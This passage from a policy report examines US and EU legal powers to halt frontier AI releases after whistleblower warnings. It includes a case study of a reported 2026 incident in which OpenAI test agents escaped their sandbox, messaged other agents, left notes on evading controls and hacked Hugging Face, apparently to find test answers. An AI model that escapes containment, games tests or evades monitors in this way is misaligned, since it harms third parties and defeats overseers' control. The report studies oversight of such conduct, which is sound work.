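OpenAI is a special case because a nonprofit controls the business, and California's Attorney General supervises charities. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta decided not to oppose the company's restructuring after OpenAI made commitments in a memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit's safety and security committee keeps the authority to require safeguards, including halting a model's release. On safety and security matters, the directors of the business must consider only the nonprofit's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

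The power to stop a release belongs to the committee, not the state. The Attorney General can use charity law to demand records from the nonprofit, and can sue if it neglects its mission. An official who received a credible report from an employee could forward it to the committee the same afternoon, and the committee could postpone a release without a judge, but only if its members agreed with the employee. The arrangement covers only OpenAI, so it would not help an employee at Anthropic, Google or xAI.

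### New York gives up its bar on unsafe releases

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill than California's SB 53. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and made the law similar to SB 53.

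The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with the usual 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will oversee the large developers. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

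The three-day reporting deadline is a useful improvement for incidents that are still unfolding, but the report still comes after harm has begun. New York's Attorney General can also use an older law, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, to investigate a business and ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality. This power is better suited to a company that habitually skips tests than to one planning to skip a test for the first time.

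### Federal protection for consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act also lets it sue for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the FTC enforces. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a private plaintiff normally has to show that irreparable harm is likely. When the FTC sues under section 13(b), the judge instead weighs the agency's chance of success against the interests at stake.

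A deception case would be easier to bring. If a company told customers that a model had passed a safety test that nobody had run, the FTC could argue that the claim was false and mattered to the customers' decisions, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. As with California's law, though, the company could answer the charge by correcting the claim, and the FTC would need another argument to stop the release.

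The FTC's argument would be that the conduct is unfair, meaning that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Catastrophic risks fit this definition poorly. The FTC once argued that a small chance of a very large injury could count as "likely". In 2016, in a case about the medical laboratory LabMD, a federal appeals court rejected that reading when it put the FTC's order on hold. Two years later the court threw out the order because it required the company to maintain reasonable data security without specifying how. An order to "make the model safe" would probably fail for the same reason.

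If a model helped someone build a weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, and the FTC could spend much of an urgent case arguing about whether it had authority to act.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has strong powers over what companies tell investors. A public company must generally report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must not mislead investors about its risks. The SEC can demand records and ask a court to stop a planned violation. These powers will reach more of the industry as AI companies sell shares. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an Anthropic prospectus that warns of "significant and unpredictable legal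 claims". However, the SEC has no power to block a model. It could block a share sale over a misleading prospectus, but a company that truthfully tells investors its model is dangerous has met its duty under securities law.

### Testing by consent

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and is the federal body best suited to understand a technical warning from a safety tester. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, CAISI evaluates models under agreements with developers but has no authority to restrict models, and it lacks money and a confirmed director. If a company refused to hand over a model, an employee's report would not give CAISI the right to demand it.

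President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a second voluntary channel. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can work with it to choose those partners.

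The threshold depends only on a model's cyber abilities, so the ability to help with biological weapons would not by itself bring a model into the scheme. Thirty days is much shorter than the 52-day response in the earlier example. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

An executive order could not have created such a requirement by itself. The legal analysis site Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute, existing or new, and that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible legal backing. But the disclaimer did not change existing statutes, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

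### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which had already been released. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Commerce allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

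Commerce acted by sending an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. It does not need a judge's approval to send one and does not have to publish it. The ordering and complying steps of the timing condition took hours.

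This is by far the fastest authority in the table, but its legal basis is shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce applied that regulation to every foreign national, including people from allied countries.

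It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a customer who queries a model receives its answer, not its weights. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on that advice since. Congress has also been considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

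Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply Commerce might make, that access gives away the technology because competitors can train their own models on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because programmers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States that version as an export. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

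A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether this order was lawful. Until a court rules on a similar order, a company that receives such a letter must either comply at once or risk serious penalties to test whether it is lawful.

Even if courts accepted the theory, the power would be oddly limited because it depends on who has access to a model, not on how dangerous the model is. A company that could verify nationality might keep serving Americans. It could also keep using a model internally as long as only US citizens and permanent residents worked with it. According to the essay, export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they might not cover published weights.

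The tester's warning might fit export law better than the cyber concerns behind the June order did, because the 2018 act also lets Commerce send these letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to any federal authority, so the tester could go straight to Commerce. Commerce would still have to find that the danger was real, and its licensing staff are not primarily model testers. CAISI is also part of Commerce and could help, but the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement.

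Anthropic objected to both the order's basis and its effect. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It still supports giving the government statutory power to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official told Fox Business the company's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls. Without published criteria, an employee cannot tell which warnings would lead Commerce to act.

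### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Treasury has used it to stop US companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But according to Harvard Law Review, the act is a weaker basis than export law for an order like the one in June. It does not allow restrictions on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor fit, because it was meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States.

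The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law about industrial supply, is better for obtaining information. President Joe Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. If Congress keeps the law in force, a president could try the same approach again and learn of a dangerous model during training, when it is easiest to stop. But the act exists mainly to get companies to produce things the government needs, so using it to stop a product would stretch the law considerably.

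### Requests and voluntary promises

The government can also ask a company to hold back a release without having to cite a law. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request therefore delayed a planned public release by about 12 days.

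The Center, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that companies now treat such requests as orders because they saw what happened to Anthropic. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since the administration may have no formal approval power while companies still find it prudent to wait for its approval.

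This informal power has a serious weakness for someone with a warning, because outsiders cannot tell when officials will use it. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). An employee who does not know what a company has agreed to cannot easily report that it has broken the agreement. Informal requests can also reduce scrutiny. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

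On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has four points, all voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate internal and external auditors' reports. Duball adds that the controls are meant to monitor models' abilities and alignment, and that the companies are to give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking by the models.

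Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies in October to report incidents. But a president's task force cannot penalise a company for not reporting unless a statute gives that power to the task force or one of its member agencies.

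A company that ignores the accord breaks no law, so an employee who reports this has not reported a violation. The promises could still become useful evidence. The California Attorney General or the FTC could demand an external auditor's reports. If a large developer writes the same commitments into its published framework, SB 53 makes them enforceable. If a company publicly claims to have working controls when its auditor has found otherwise, both the FTC and California could treat the claim as deceptive and act on it before the controls fail.

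## What the European Union's AI Office can order

The European Union has an explicit power to stop the supply of an AI model, which US authorities mostly lack. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it without a court's permission. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which could deal with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. Since then, "the office can compel", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

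The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

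A warning has more legal force in the EU than in California because the EU requires developers to mitigate systemic risks. When an employee reports a danger to California's Attorney General, the company may not have broken any rule. In the EU, a developer that leaves a serious systemic risk unaddressed is probably already breaking the law, so evidence of the danger is also evidence of a violation.

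### From an alert to a recall

The Act's powers range from gathering information to removing a model from the market. A case can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Suspicion is a low standard, and some panel members, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, could quickly understand a safety tester's report. After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers but does not have to. Recital 163, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering investigations, but recitals are not legally binding.

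Article 91 lets the Commission demand, without waiting for an alert, the documents that a developer must keep and any further information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission sets the deadline for the answer. In the case of the tester who found that nobody had run the biological weapons test, the AI Office could ask for the test logs and the draft report on the day it read the warning.

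Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to check compliance if the information it has gathered is "insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". The words "in particular" mean that the Office can investigate without such an alert.

For these evaluations, the Office can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, under the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. No US authority described in the previous section can demand anything like this.

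The stop power is in Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

- comply with the Act's general duties, such as keeping technical documents;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The Commission can only "request" that a company withdraw or recall a model, but it can fine a company that ignores the request. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers copies that customers already have. For a hosted model, both would mean switching off access in the EU. Neither would retrieve weights that the developer had already published.

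A recall is the harshest measure, yet it has the fewest written conditions. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require mitigation, but Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall. The Commission also does not have to hold the "structured dialogue" in which a company can offer commitments, although Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, expects that one will usually come first. If a company offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

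The Commission must ordinarily give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, because Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. It can skip this hearing if the matter is too urgent. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and a company facing a recall would certainly argue that the Commission should have evaluated the model or tried something milder. So the Commission would probably want an evaluation before it recalled a widely used model, unless the evidence was already very strong.

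### How fast an order could come

If the Commission gives the company in the tester's case ten working days to respond, that takes two of the three weeks before the release. The Commission then has one week to read the report, get the logs and draft a decision, which is very little time for a large bureaucracy.

The July procedural rules offer a quicker route. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures "on grounds of urgency", including a ban on making a model available. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie finding" that the company has infringed the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

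The tester's evidence suits this route well, because a developer that skips its test for biological weapons and records a pass has apparently broken its duties to test the model and assess the risks. The Commission would still have to explain why a model whose danger is unknown threatened serious damage, as California would in court, but it could act without first persuading a judge. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Under the EU treaties, the decision would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it, which makes an EU order harder to delay than some Californian injunctions.

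The interim power may not be lawful. The Act does not mention interim measures against developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission put them into rules meant to settle the details of evaluations and fines. A company could argue that only the EU's legislators can grant such a power. The Commission might answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the urgency exception lets it skip the hearing.

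Fines come too late to stop a release but can make companies cooperate earlier. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The company must get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the tester had only 21 days. As Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing to hand over information is itself punishable. So is refusing access to a model or giving a misleading answer. A company that wants to hide a skipped test therefore risks a second penalty as soon as the Commission asks for information.

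### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office runs a confidential online tool for whistleblowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes it as a channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible breaches, and says the public and companies that build on the models have separate channels for complaints. An employee can therefore send a warning directly to the body with the power to order a stop, which nobody can do in California.

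The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to forbid retaliation against people who report breaches of the EU laws it covers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Before then, someone who reported such a breach could count on protection only if the same conduct also violated another law the Directive covered, such as the rules on product safety or data protection.

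The Directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and it covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as those that have already occurred. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. The Directive sets no minimum number of deaths, but the report must concern a breach of the law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose, so a danger that the Act does not cover would not qualify.

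The Directive works through the employment laws of the member states, which will rarely help someone who works in San Francisco, and SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators. An OpenAI employee in Dublin therefore has a protected way to reach the AI Office, but a colleague in California who knows more about the model probably does not. The tool can hide who sent a report, but if only five people knew about a missing test, the company could make a good guess.

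Under the Directive, a member state authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days, then give the person feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. Feedback means telling the person what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. These deadlines don't bind the AI Office, although the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. Companies' internal channels also have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

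These periods are of little use when a release is days away. If the tester reports 21 days before the release, an authority can still meet its deadlines by confirming receipt a week later and giving its first substantive answer about 11 weeks after the release. If the release is five days away, even the confirmation can come after it. The Directive requires authorities to follow up diligently but sets no date by which they must investigate or intervene. An authority can move faster, and the Directive lets member states allow overloaded authorities to deal with serious breaches first.

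The Directive also protects an employee who goes to the press or the public if the employee reasonably believes that a breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or if an authority has failed to take appropriate action within the three or six months. SB 53 has no such provision. An employee in the EU with five days left could report to the AI Office and a newspaper on the same morning, though a court might later disagree that the danger was imminent.

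### The first four months

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, but only to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers whose models carry systemic risk additional questions. More than 30 companies received requests. The Commission did not name them, but Cornelißen reports that it wrote mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

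AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. On 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

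On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the hacking. The AI Office had sent both requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the same day that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

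No formal evaluation, restriction, recall or fine against a frontier developer under these powers appears to have become public by early December, about four months after the Commission confirmed its talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. The talks may have led the companies to tighten their testing in ways that outsiders cannot see. But the record so far is not an encouraging sign of how quickly the Commission can issue an order.

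Staffing is one likely reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people. A Commission official gave slightly different figures in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026): 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

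Three dozen specialists, probably more than any US state has, are enough to investigate one or two urgent reports, but they would struggle to examine thirty developers at once. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office can also appoint outside experts, and it can choose members of the scientific panel without a public call for applicants, which would save time in an emergency.

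The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Recalling a leading American model would be a much bigger provocation.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, before the companies had put the models on the EU market, and they exposed a disagreement about whether the Act applies at that stage. If it does not, the AI Office has no clear power over a model during the period when an insider's warning would be most useful.

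The Act's text more plainly supports critics of the Commission's position. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company is a "provider", the Act's word for a developer with duties, only if it places a model on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply". Bot Mutiny recounts that he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

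The Commission reads the duties more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers must assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense for a model that the company does eventually sell, because an assessment that began on release day would come too late to guide the training or the safeguards. The Commission also seems to have already applied the Act to a testing incident. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on models escaping a test in May.

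A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model gets out and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agent broke into, has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives this argument some support, because it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to fit into that definition. The official also shifts the question from where a model is sold to where it does harm, while the Act's definitions depend on sale and use. The critics therefore probably have the better case on escaped models that nobody has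 released, though no EU court has ruled on the question.

It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses every day but does not sell. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. The exemption ends when a system is "put into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". If staff in a developer's Paris office use a new model to write code, the company has arguably put an AI system into service there.

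"Putting into service" applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools built around a model, but the AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93 concern the models themselves. Recital 97 helps to connect the two. It would exempt a company's own model only if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to that chatbot. A model used only by one American research team probably would not be essential to any product or service, and some of the most capable models may be kept this way.

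The dispute affects the AI Office's power to issue orders more than its power to get information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers whatever happens to their unreleased models, because they all sell other models in the EU. The AI Office can ask how they secure and monitor the models on sale, and their answers will often describe staff, test environments and safeguards that they also use for the next model. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, but the three companies' recent models discussed earlier are all newer than that.

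Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its clearest power to stop a model would not cover internal use. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model limits its supply to others, and "making available" means supply "on the Union market". In the tester's case, the Commission could block the model's release in the EU, but hundreds of the company's staff could keep using it in California and the company could still release it in the United States.

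To change what happens inside the company, the Commission would have to evaluate the model and then require mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that mitigation could include cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixed the safety problems. That might have prevented the summer's break-ins, but the Commission would have had to order it before the tests began. Pandit also warned that a company can respond to an order by saying it has shut down that model and now uses a different one.

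## What authorities did after AI warnings and incidents from 2024 to 2026

There is no public record of an employee's report leading an authority to stop a dangerous AI model before it did harm. Authorities responded to several warnings and incidents between 2024 and 2026, mostly by asking for information and mostly after the harm had occurred.

Few of these authorities got a company to change what it did, so full response times are mostly unavailable. A more practical measure is the number of days from the warning or incident to the authority's first public step. This can overstate the delay, because officials often work on a case for weeks before they announce it. It can also make an authority look more responsive than it was if its first step was only a letter.

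### Two complaints from 2024

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to ordinary requests. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. Jones wrote to US senators in January 2024. On 6 March he wrote to the FTC chair and Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but announced no action. Within two days, after press coverage, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about. The public had been using the tool for months, so the harm was already under way.

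Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements in a letter to the agency's chair dated 1 July 2024, which became public on 13 July. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. More than two years later, the SEC has announced no action over the agreements. If the allegation was right, some staff would have kept quiet, so harm had already occurred by the time of the complaint.

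These cases are weak evidence of how an agency would treat an urgent warning, because neither complaint described an imminent catastrophe. But in both cases, the company changed its conduct under pressure from the press while the agency announced nothing.

### Two early tests in California

California moved much faster in January 2026, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Victims, users and journalists raised the alarm publicly. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January, about two weeks after the images began to spread, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Later that week he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

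Such a letter has no legal force of its own, but it carries the threat of a lawsuit. xAI announced new limits on these images the day the investigation began, although regulators in other countries were also pressing it. Bonta was in a stronger position than an official with a safety tester's report would be, because anyone could see the harm and producing sexual images of children is plainly illegal.

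A month later, on 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" hacking ability. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that the release broke SB 53. The group read OpenAI's published framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) for any such model. OpenAI had not applied those safeguards.

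OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had found no sign this one could. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later had announced no action over the release. Nobody has publicly traced any harm to the missing safeguards.

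The Midas Project could not compare the framework with OpenAI's safety report until the company published the report on release day. An employee might have seen the gap weeks earlier and warned the Attorney General of a coming violation. Even then, the state would have had to argue over what a rule meant when OpenAI had written it and could rewrite it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and confined the agents to computers meant to have no internet access. Hundreds of agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to California's later complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters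 Wire, 2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that they reached five customer datasets.

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages where other agents can read them |
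| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service; staff rebuild it, and the hacking tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

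OpenAI and its critics give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the unusual activity. Bonta maintains that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion by its own agents until after Hugging Face had stopped it. Hugging Face also reported the attack to the FBI, which was the first authority to learn of it.

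KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the incident caused no death, injury or catastrophe and happened during a safety test. Whether the exclusion for tests applied is debatable, because it covers a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking. But the state would also have had to show that the agents' conduct revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials learned of the incident even though the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

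### The six weeks before the break-in

An OpenAI employee saw agents misbehaving in late May and so had a real chance to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, agents first accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May, 46 days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

If a member of the team had gone to the Attorney General that day and the response had taken 52 days, as in the earlier example, it would have come on 17 July, six days after the break-in began and one day after Hugging Face disclosed it. An authority that responded a week sooner could have acted before the break-in. It would only have needed to get OpenAI to suspend its hacking tests until someone had checked the isolation, not to ban a model.

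The employee would have had difficulty bringing the report under SB 53. Few people in May could have shown reasonable cause to expect 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from an agent that used the internet without permission. Reporting a violation would have been easier because it would not have required predicting a catastrophe. Bonta now alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring its own framework called for, and an employee who knew of such a failure in May could have reported it.

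The more serious obstacle is that the people who saw the signs may not have understood them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They removed exposed credentials, had the service rebuilt and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. A message from the first team to those leaders could have kept the tests switched off, and it would have worked far faster than any report to the state. The law's internal channel for anonymous reports is meant for such warnings, but an employee has to recognise an odd result as a danger before using it.

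### Letters and subpoenas from the states

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, 13 days after the company's disclosure (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the break-in until it could run such tests safely. They could not order a halt without going to court.

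In the letter, the attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for protected whistleblowing, evidently thinking that insiders had more to tell. Some of what they already knew had come from staff or people close to staff, but through the press. They cited Reuters reports that an agent had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, that earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems, and that employees could not always keep up with the volume of test data. Four "people familiar with" the company's training practices had described the last problem. If they were employees, SB 53 did not expressly protect them for speaking to Reuters.

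Alabama went further on its own. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after the disclosure, to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

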